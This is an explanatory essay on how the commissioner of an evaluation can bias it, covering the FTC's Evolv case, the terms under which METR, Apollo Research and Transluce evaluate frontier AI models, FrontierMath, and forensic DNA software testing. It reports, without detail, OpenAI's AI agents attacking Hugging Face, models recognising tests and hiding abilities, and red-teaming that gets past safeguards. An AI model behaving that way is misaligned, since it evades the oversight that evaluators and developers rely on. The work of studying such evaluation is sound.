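In November 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Evolv and settled the same day. One count concerned claims about what the scanner could detect, and the other concerned the university test. According to the summary in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv advertised the report as independent without disclosing that it had helped design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored the centre's lunches.

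Evolv disagreed with the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. In a statement published in SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), it said the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". No court has ruled on whether the report was deceptive, and Evolv paid no money.

The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), addresses selective reporting. Evolv may make claims about its products or about test results only if it has reliable evidence that supports them "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A company under this rule can't safely advertise one good test while withholding several bad ones. But the order doesn't require Evolv to publish any test, so buyers still can't tell how many were done. It covers only Evolv, and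 it came more than two and a half years after the report.

The order also gave schools that signed between April 2022 and June 2023 the right to cancel their contracts, unless they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more. The exclusion for trials makes sense if schools that tested the scanners themselves relied less on the advertising. Utica bought its scanners in March 2022, apparently a few weeks too early to qualify.

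## How AI developers commission outside evaluators

The companies that build the most advanced AI models also use them, for instance to write code and run experiments, and they choose most of the outsiders who evaluate the models. A school district that buys a weapons scanner can at least ask the seller difficult questions, but when OpenAI or Anthropic tests a new model for internal use, there is no separate buyer to do this.

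Developers do most of the testing themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work the company gives to outsiders. Some test a model with their own methods, others review OpenAI's methods, and specialists such as biologists try the model on tasks from their field and rate how much it helps.

In 2026 a few evaluators began to work inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agreements that followed are unusually public, so outsiders can see which decisions the developers kept.

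### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Anthropic first gave this access to METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI must approve the individual Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

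OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that payment never depends on the results. METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does accept a large amount of free use of the companies' models. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK and EU governments. METR's *Updates* page reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Transluce is also taking no payment for its OpenAI pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing, devices and desks.

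An evaluator that turns down a fee has one less reason to please the developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to do the work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had a similar reason to be lenient because they wanted plants to hire them again, though METR's choices were far milder than the auditors' invented readings.

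Personal ties may matter too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues flatly that it is not, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure lets readers discount METR's findings but doesn't remove the ties.

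Some of the other evaluators have more obvious commercial interests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Anthropic's models, so it gains if customers trust those models, whatever it is paid for evaluating them.

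### Which model, how much access and how long

Outside evaluators used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. The problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Evaluators also learn little from such tests about the company's own precautions, such as whether its monitoring covers every AI agent it runs. Apollo Research adds that models can suspect they are being tested, which weakens any test they recognise.

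Some older arrangements were less limited. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies, that assessors of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates. For GPT-5, OpenAI let some assessors test versions without the usual safeguards and read the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. This reasoning may reveal that a model is hiding an ability even when its answers do not.

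The newer arrangements give evaluators more access, though how much more varies. At Anthropic, six METR staff have company laptops and office space, and use internal tools with nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

OpenAI's assessors have narrower access, even though Altman used the same phrase. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will see a handful of models, selected internal evaluations and a large number of records from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo Research's staff can talk freely only to pre-approved employees. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything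 substantive.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers conversations with employees important because "they help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

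An evaluator can only request documents it knows about. If a monitoring system failed for a week and nobody mentions it, an evaluator limited to a list of approved files may never find out. An evaluator who can read ordinary staff conversations is more likely to learn of the failure.

The time allowed also varies widely. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December 2026. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI. Finding nothing in four months is better evidence than finding nothing in six weeks, if access is equally good.

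### Who sets the questions

In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for how they should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Each pilot has an agreed subject. Apollo Research will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI and METR agreed on the run, but METR will set its own priorities within it.

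These questions are better than the ones in the pymetrics audit, which established that the company ran a fairness check but not whether its games identified good employees. Apollo Research could find a serious problem by testing its four claims. But the assessments focus on alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. A good result would provide little evidence about whether the same model gives dangerous medical advice.

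An outsider may also receive only the developer's own account. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download and modify, it first retrained the model to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review those experiments rather than repeat them. It changed some of its methods in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. METR staff based one review of an Anthropic risk assessment solely on the company's internal report. A reviewer who sees only the developer's account can find a bad argument in it, but is unlikely to discover a test that the company left out.

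### Who controls the report

OpenAI's 2025 post included excerpts from its contracts with assessors, who could publish only after "review and approval in writing" by OpenAI. The contracts classed the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors published their work. But an assessor that needed written approval could not guarantee that a bad result would be published.

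The agreements from late 2026 give evaluators more freedom.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can redact | Information in categories agreed in advance; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Can request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
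| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other terms | Anthropic cannot veto publication | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

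Anthropic's categories include customer data, legally privileged communications and details of how its models are built. The restriction on Transluce could matter more than any redaction, because its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model, and if they find that the model deceives people, they can tell the company but not the public. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also handles disputes that OpenAI's executives have not resolved.

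Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions that the company ignored a warning from its monitoring system. Under Apollo Research's rule about employees, Apollo can publish this if it finds the warning in the records or if OpenAI confirms the story. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of things that only its staff know.

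OpenAI can also ask the assessor to delay publication so that it can fix a problem first. Security researchers commonly give companies this time because attackers can exploit a published flaw until it is fixed. But if the delay is long enough for a new model to replace the one tested, the report may come out after interest in the old model has faded.

The right to talk about redactions is valuable because readers who don't know that anything is missing will give the published evidence too much weight, as doctors did when companies left failed drug trials unpublished. If an evaluator can say that the strongest evidence is missing, readers can correct for this, though they still can't tell what that evidence was.

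### How the terms have worked

METR has already had to use this right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. When crime laboratories offered NIST's reviewers a private look at their DNA validations, the reviewers declined because they wanted to avoid this kind of dependence.

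METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's (2026) review of an earlier risk report was harsher and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions.

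These criticisms are evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what it is shown, but they are weaker evidence about evaluators in general because outsiders see only published reviews. Anthropic had the right to veto one review from October 2026, which METR had begun before the new terms applied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during the company's review.

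METR's assessment of four companies had a different weakness. No company could veto the public report, but any of them could drop out without a public explanation before approving the release of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew after seeing what the assessment was likely to find. There is no sign that one did, but the possibility makes the four companies a less reliable guide to the rest of the industry, because a company with more to hide would have had more reason to leave.

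### FrontierMath

An evaluator's work can also look independent because nobody knows who commissioned it. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred new, very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. At the time, the best models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

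OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper on the day o3 was announced, but many of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of it only in January 2025, when an online post pointed it out. Epoch said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and admitted that it should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

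OpenAI's access to the answers was the more serious issue for the score. A model trained on the solutions could do well without being good at mathematics. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. Epoch was preparing a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see, which is a much better safeguard than a verbal promise.

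When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, compared with OpenAI's headline score of 25% from December. The 15-point gap doesn't measure the effect of commissioning, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably allowed its model much more computing time, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, close to Epoch's, for a setting with less computing. The main problem with the 25% headline was that it described conditions most users would never get.

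Disclosing the funding in November would have let contributors decide whether they wanted to work on an OpenAI project, even though it would not have changed any answers. It would also have prompted readers to ask, before the score appeared, who held the solutions.

### The developers' case for control

Developers have good reasons to keep some control, and security is the best of them. Details of an unreleased model could help a competitor, a hostile government or a criminal, and each outsider with access gives attackers another route to those details. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive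 information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

Evaluators can reduce this risk without giving up their independence. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved can see the most sensitive information, and they refer to unreleased models by codename. Evaluators can also reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and computers. Security is a good reason to vet staff and remove particular technical details, but a poor reason to let the developer choose the questions or block an unwelcome conclusion.

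Evaluations are harder to free from developers' control when they depend on developers' expertise. OpenAI asked for a review of its gpt-oss experiments because few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat them. An evaluator who doesn't know how to get the best out of a model may also wrongly conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability. An AI agent consists of a model and the software around it, and better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore miss what the agent can do.

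Speed also matters, because developers release models so often that a slow evaluation may describe a model people no longer use. An evaluator who already has a contract and knows the systems can work faster. But someone else could choose the evaluator the developer signs with, so the need for speed supports standing contracts more than it supports letting the developer choose.

### A publicly funded evaluator

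The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI models. The institute is publicly funded and sells no AI, so it is more independent of developers than any contractor they hire. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access to models before release.

Public money does not solve the problem of access, however. The government created the institute without legal power to demand a model, so the institute has had to rely on developers' cooperation to test anything they haven't released. A developer that dislikes its findings could offer less access next time. The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. These interests are less direct than a supplier's, but they are a reason to want the institute to publish its results and the terms of its access.

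The public and private systems also overlap. The institute helps fund METR, and OpenAI had both test o3. Two favourable reports are weaker evidence when the evaluators share funding, methods and staff networks than when they are unconnected.

### Proposed standards and pooled funding

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, including what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A common format would make it easier to compare different companies' terms, which now takes a lot of reading.

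The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on auditing standards but does not carry out audits. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Such a scale would help because "independently audited" can now describe anything from reading a company's report to spending months with its data.

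In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a report with developers' guidance on third-party assessments. The companies know a lot about what makes an assessment practical, but they are also the ones being assessed, so it would be odd to let their guidance decide what counts as independent.

Any such standard has to work with few agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Unlike a financial auditor, who can check accounts against established rules, an AI evaluator often has to decide what the rules should be. For now, publishing the evidence seems more useful than certifying that a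 company has passed.

Pooled funding would keep an evaluator's income from depending on any one client. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a body they don't control could choose and pay the evaluators, as a central fund did in the Gujarat experiment. The Frontier Model Forum's members and several philanthropists have paid more than $10 million into an AI Safety Fund for outside research, but the fund makes grants and doesn't assign evaluators to companies. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and access.

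METR's reliance on donors is a partial version of this. It means METR doesn't depend on the companies' money, but it may create another bias, because many people who give to AI safety groups already worry about catastrophe. An evaluator that kept finding little danger might have more trouble raising another $71 million.

### What the law requires

Laws and official agreements have begun to require outside evaluation, but they do less to stop developers from choosing the evaluator. In the EU, developers who sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for a qualified evaluator but found none. The developer finds and appoints the evaluator. Signing is voluntary, though it is a convenient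 way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026. The law, SB 315, requires the audits starting in 2028. Its effect will depend largely on how officials and courts interpret "independent". An auditor that owns no shares in a developer could still want its contract renewed, and annual audits make renewal more valuable.

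Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, and with so little time, they may well turn to organisations they already know.

### Whether anyone has measured the bias

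No published study appears to have measured the effect of commissioning on the results of frontier AI evaluations. In other fields, researchers have compared antidepressant trials by funder and, in an experiment, misled psychologists about which side had hired them.

Existing reports are a poor basis for comparing evaluations done with developers to those done without them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluations, 12 done in partnership with developers and three with no company involvement. Those three all covered Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, while the partnerships were with American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If METR's partnered reports were gentler, it would be impossible to tell whether the partnerships or the models were the reason.

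Evidence from other fields gives some reason to expect that who commissions an evaluation affects its findings. Psychologists' scores favoured the side that hired them more strongly on the instrument that required more judgement, and assessing whether a model might turn against its developers requires a great deal of judgement. However, METR takes no fee and has publicly criticised its hosts, while Gujarat's auditors had little reason to criticise their clients.

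Researchers could start by having two teams assess the same model, only one of which needs the developer's goodwill for future work. They could also compare evaluators' private reports with the published versions, as Turner and colleagues compared regulators' files with medical journals. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will soon have both versions of Transluce's.

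## What adversarial testing shows, and its limits

An outside evaluator of an AI model often needs the developer's permission to do further evaluations, but a defence lawyer doesn't need to stay on good terms with the supplier of DNA software. The lawyer wants to test the program where it is most likely to be wrong about the client. Such tests can expose faults that ordinary validation misses, but they are a poor guide to how common those faults are.

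### Testing the cases that matter

Abebe and colleagues give this kind of testing a formal definition. Let A be the program and Q a distribution of test cases, such as DNA mixtures from two people. A performance check, written check(A, Q), returns Pass if the program does well enough on Q, for example by keeping its error rate below 1%. Otherwise it returns Fail. The tester chooses a family F of these distributions, and the program passes the whole test only if

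check(A, Q) = Pass for every Q in F.

A single Fail fails the program, so the result depends on the program's worst performance in the family, not its average. The defence chooses the family and the check, including the threshold for passing.

In Abebe and colleagues' example, the evidence is a mixture from two people with 100–200 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram), and one person left two to four times as much as the other. The defence tests the program on three sets of two-person mixtures: one with the same amount of DNA as the evidence, one from the same manufacturer's equipment, and one with a ratio between 2:1 and 4:1. The defence could also demand samples that match on several features at once, which would resemble the evidence more closely but be fewer in number.

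To show why averages aren't enough, Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that gets 99% of DNA mixtures right and always gets the other 1% wrong. In a validation with 1,000 mixtures, it would make about ten errors, and a jury might hear that it is 99% accurate. But if the defendant's sample belongs to the 1%, the program will get it wrong. Testing even ten mixtures of that kind separately would reveal the problem.

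Dan Krane, a defence expert, made a similar argument in *U.S. v. Ortiz*, one of the cases in which a court excluded STRmix's output. A police analyst had estimated that five people contributed to the DNA on a gun, and the program returned a likelihood ratio of 540 million for Francisco Ortiz. According to Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial*, Krane showed good reason to think six or more people had contributed. Nobody had validated the program for that many. Krane only had to show that the program's validation didn't cover the sample, not that the software had an error.

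A tester could make any program fail by choosing only cases that the program is known to get wrong. To prevent this, Abebe and colleagues rely on the legal rule that evidence must be relevant. If the defence tested five-person mixtures in a case about a two-person mixture, the prosecution could probably have the results excluded. The definition doesn't settle what happens when the two sides disagree about which samples are relevant.

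The family also has to be large enough to test. So many factors affect DNA software that a tester who tried to match all of them might have no samples left. Under Abebe and colleagues' rule, a program fails a check if there are too few samples to measure its performance with confidence, so no program could pass a test with no samples.

A good program can also fail a large family of checks by chance. If the program has a 5% chance of an unlucky failure on each of 20 independent checks, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Testers should therefore say how many checks they ran. Much the same remedy applies to the reverse problem, in which a supplier runs many tests and publishes the best result.

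### The fight over TrueAllele's code

A defence team can test a program only if the supplier or a court gives the team access. Abebe and colleagues report that some suppliers refuse research licences to academics who want to evaluate their software, while telling judges that the same software is subject to peer review.

A dispute over access to TrueAllele's source code reached an appeal court after a 2017 shooting in Jersey City. Prosecutors had used the program to link Corey Pickett to DNA on a revolver, and his lawyers asked for the code. Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert look at it under supervision and on camera. The expert could take notes only by hand and would face an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Perlin, the company's chief executive, estimated that reading all 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years.

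The trial judge refused to order fuller access, but the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey reversed that decision in February 2021 in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett*. It held that a defendant who first shows a particular need can see the code and development records of novel DNA software, under an order protecting the supplier's secrets, to challenge its reliability before trial. Judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the supplier's intellectual property, and anything else relevant to the case.

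The court's main reason was that nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked whether the code correctly carried out the company's published method. A validation study offers some reassurance about this, but any later change to the program can introduce new errors. Upturn, a group that campaigns on technology and justice, told the court that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every validation study the prosecution cited.

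### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

The Appellate Division also pointed to errors in two other programs. One was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed for its own laboratory, so the deployer was also the supplier. Abebe and colleagues report that it was used in more than 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017.

A federal judge gave the defence access to FST's code. According to Upturn, the defence expert Nathan Adams then found that the program had coding errors and didn't follow the method used in its validation studies. Two computer scientists told the New Jersey court that FST contained a "secret function" that tended to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The court concluded that the program was unreliable and "had to be eliminated".

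The prosecution disputed this account in Elson's *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, which points out that a state DNA committee found no merit in a complaint about FST, an accreditation body called the allegations unfounded, and the state's inspector general declined to investigate. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a decision to admit FST's results. The city's laboratory said it had changed programs to keep up with FBI standards, and it continued to use FST for new comparisons in old cases.

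Elson also quotes an article by STRmix's developers, who describe the function as "minor and largely innocuous". They say that testing revealed the function and that it was then confirmed in the code. Both sides therefore accept that FST contained a function its documentation left out, but they disagree about how much it mattered. The regulators' support and the appeal ruling are evidence that the program had some value. Rerunning the old cases with and without the function would show more directly how much it mattered.

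### How STRmix's faults came to light

The court's other example was STRmix, in which it said analysts had discovered coding errors in 2015 after the supplier "was forced to reveal its source code". STRmix (2021) replied that laboratory analysts in Queensland, Australia, had found the fault in question while using the program, and that no one had ever found a fault by reviewing its code. In a later murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) agreed that a computer scientist's claims to the Pickett court about STRmix, taken from a newspaper, were inaccurate.

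The supplier counted 14 faults in released versions up to February 2021. Users or the supplier's staff noticed three because the program gave odd results. They found the other 11 by recalculating the program's intermediate results separately and comparing the answers. In total, the supplier's team found nine and users found five.

One user found three faults during an internal validation. The user was probably Steven Myers of the California Department of Justice, who, according to Lemieux, found three faults by repeating the program's calculations for individual samples in Excel. A customer's own study can evidently catch faults that the supplier missed, if someone checks the program's arithmetic rather than just whether the final answers seem sensible.

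These figures support the prosecution's argument that testing finds more faults than reading code. But outsiders had inspected STRmix's code only three times, while laboratories were running the program routinely, so testing had many more chances to find faults. The figures also come from the supplier. In another case, outside reviewers did find significant errors in a breathalyser's code after New Jersey's highest court ordered the maker to disclose it (*State v. Chun*, 2008).

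The prosecution also cited the DNA commission whose recommendations Coble and Buckleton co-wrote. The commission doesn't consider examining source code useful in legal cases, and expects a rigorous validation to reveal coding errors. As a developer of STRmix, Buckleton has an interest in this advice.

Testing a program and reading its code are partly complementary. Abebe and colleagues note that reading code can reveal a programming mistake but shows little about how often the program is wrong unless someone also runs it. STRmix's developers say that a test usually turns up something odd first, and someone then searches the code for the cause. A defence expert who wanted to work this way would need to both run the program and read its code.

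### How far the errors changed results

STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists 15 faults that affected likelihood ratios. The supplier describes many of the effects as minor. It says that three faults, which it corrected together, usually changed the ratio by less than a factor of ten. A change of that size could matter if the ratio is 20, though it is small if the ratio is a billion.

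The Queensland fault received the most publicity. Newspapers linked it to 60 cases, and the laboratory reissued statements in 24 of them. STRmix says the ratio changed slightly in some of the 24 and stayed the same in others, and that every correction came before the case went to court. Some ratios stayed the same partly because Australian laboratories report anything above 100 billion as 100 billion, so a calculation could be wrong without affecting the number in the statement.

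When the supplier tested another correction, the largest change was a ratio that fell from 114 to 0.2. STRmix counts this among the changes it calls small. A ratio of 114 is weak support by the standards of DNA evidence, but it favours the suspect's presence in the mixture, while 0.2 favours the suspect's absence by a factor of five, so a jury might well treat the two results differently.

A third fault arose when a count in the calculation exceeded about 2.15 billion, the largest number the program had room to store. The supplier fixed the problem in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. The fault usually stopped the program with an error message, but in rare cases the program could finish and wrongly exclude someone who had contributed DNA. A laboratory that had validated the corrected version would have had no reason to expect the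 fault to return.

None of this suggests that STRmix is usually wrong. The supplier has also published the software's faults, so others can debate them. The supplier uses the word "minor", but whether a particular change was minor depends on how close the original ratio was to 1 and on the other evidence in the case.

### When designers attack their own work

Even a test meant to find failures may be too weak to find any. Lerer (2025) argued for the defence in the Caneiro case, in *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, that STRmix's documented tests mostly checked that the program did what its developers intended and seldom included attempts to break it. The judge admitted the program's results anyway. Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in their field, where it is easier to measure.

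Image classifiers are programs that identify what a picture shows. A change to the picture too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong answer, and researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They have proposed hundreds of defences against such examples. The designers of a defence usually test it by attacking it themselves, and they report that it works if they can't find an adversarial example.

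A defence may survive an attack only because the attack was weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues report in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that stronger attacks later broke most published defences. Some defences had only made adversarial examples harder for a standard attack to find, so attackers who adapted to the particular defence could still find them.

Zimmermann and colleagues devised a way to detect weak attacks by deliberately adding a flaw to the defended classifier. They make two groups of copies of an ordinary picture, the first with changes smaller than the largest an attacker may make and the second with changes of the full permitted size. They then keep most of the classifier but retrain its final stage to give the two groups different answers. The original picture gets the same answer as the first group, so every copy in the second is an adversarial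 example.

The designers' original attack then has to find at least one adversarial example in the modified classifier. If it can't, its failure against the real defence is no evidence that the defence works. The researchers also try random changes, because a planted flaw that random guessing can find would make the test too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the check to 13 defences from peer-reviewed papers, and the designers' original attacks failed it in 11 cases. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and they broke the other two themselves. The stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the check. Most of the 13 defences were already known to be flawed, so the result shows that the check is good at catching weak tests, but not how common weak tests are. An attack can also pass the check by finding the planted flaw and still miss a natural one.

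Code reviewers could be tested the same way, by inserting a known fault into a copy of a DNA program and seeing whether they find it. Something similar happened by accident with STRmix. Its supplier acknowledges that some of the program's known faults were already in the code during the three outside inspections, and that none of the reviewers detected them. This weakens both the claim by defence experts that code review is essential and any supplier's claim that a clean inspection proves its code is sound.

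Recent red-teaming, in which testers try to get past an AI model's safeguards, shows that safeguards can pass a developer's routine tests and still fail against more determined outsiders.

### A failure found and a failure rate

A failure found by an adversarial tester proves that the product can fail, but is weak evidence of how often it will. If a tester tries 1,000 unusual samples and the product gets one wrong, the error rate in casework could be far lower than 1 in 1,000, because the tester chose samples that were likely to cause trouble, or higher, if the tester overlooked a common problem.

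Measuring a rate requires a random sample of the cases in which people will use the product. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%. With 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

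The bound applies only to the kind of case in the sample. To show that the error rate is below 1% in each of Abebe and colleagues' three sets of mixtures, a tester would need about 300 error-free results for each set, though a mixture with the right features could count towards more than one. Testers must also be able to recognise a failure, which is difficult with likelihood ratios.

Random samples are also likely to miss rare faults. After the Queensland fault emerged, a review of more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand found 22 instances of it, or at most about one in 900. A random sample of 300 of those cases would have had at least a 70% chance of containing none. The fault required a particular combination of circumstances, which the supplier admits it had thought unlikely and had not specifically tested. An adversarial tester is more likely to find such a fault, because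 it makes sense for them to try unlikely combinations.

The two methods work well in sequence. In this example, an analyst noticed the fault in use, and the review of past cases then showed roughly how often it occurred. Without the review, the defence could have called the fault widespread and the supplier could have called it negligible, both with little evidence.

If an adversarial tester finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how likely the tester was to detect a fault if there was one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a program has a serious fault. After a tester finds nothing, that probability falls to 9% if the tester would detect the fault 90% of the time, but only to 47% if the tester would detect it 10% of the time. Planted flaws are useful partly because they give a rough estimate of this detection rate, which testers otherwise have to guess.

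### Adversaries have clients too

The defence in the Caneiro case commissioned two reviews of STRmix's code, and neither was complete. Nathan Adams, who had also examined FST, had three days with one version and couldn't get a copy to run. He said he had told the supplier's lawyers about the problem, but Lemieux found that he hadn't asked the supplier for help. Adams also hinted at flaws he had seen in earlier reviews, but confidentiality agreements prevented him from describing them. The judge gave Adams's opinions minimal weight.

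Paul Martin, a computer scientist, looked at two versions of STRmix and thought the code was professional and well written. But he read only parts of it closely and said he wasn't "bug hunting", because the defence hadn't hired him for that. One of his concerns was that the older version, 2.5.11, lacked a safeguard against numbers too large for the program to store. STRmix's own list of faults includes one of that kind in every version from 2.4 to 2.7.0. So even a limited reading pointed to a real weakness, though the judge described most of Martin's opinions as superficial impressions.

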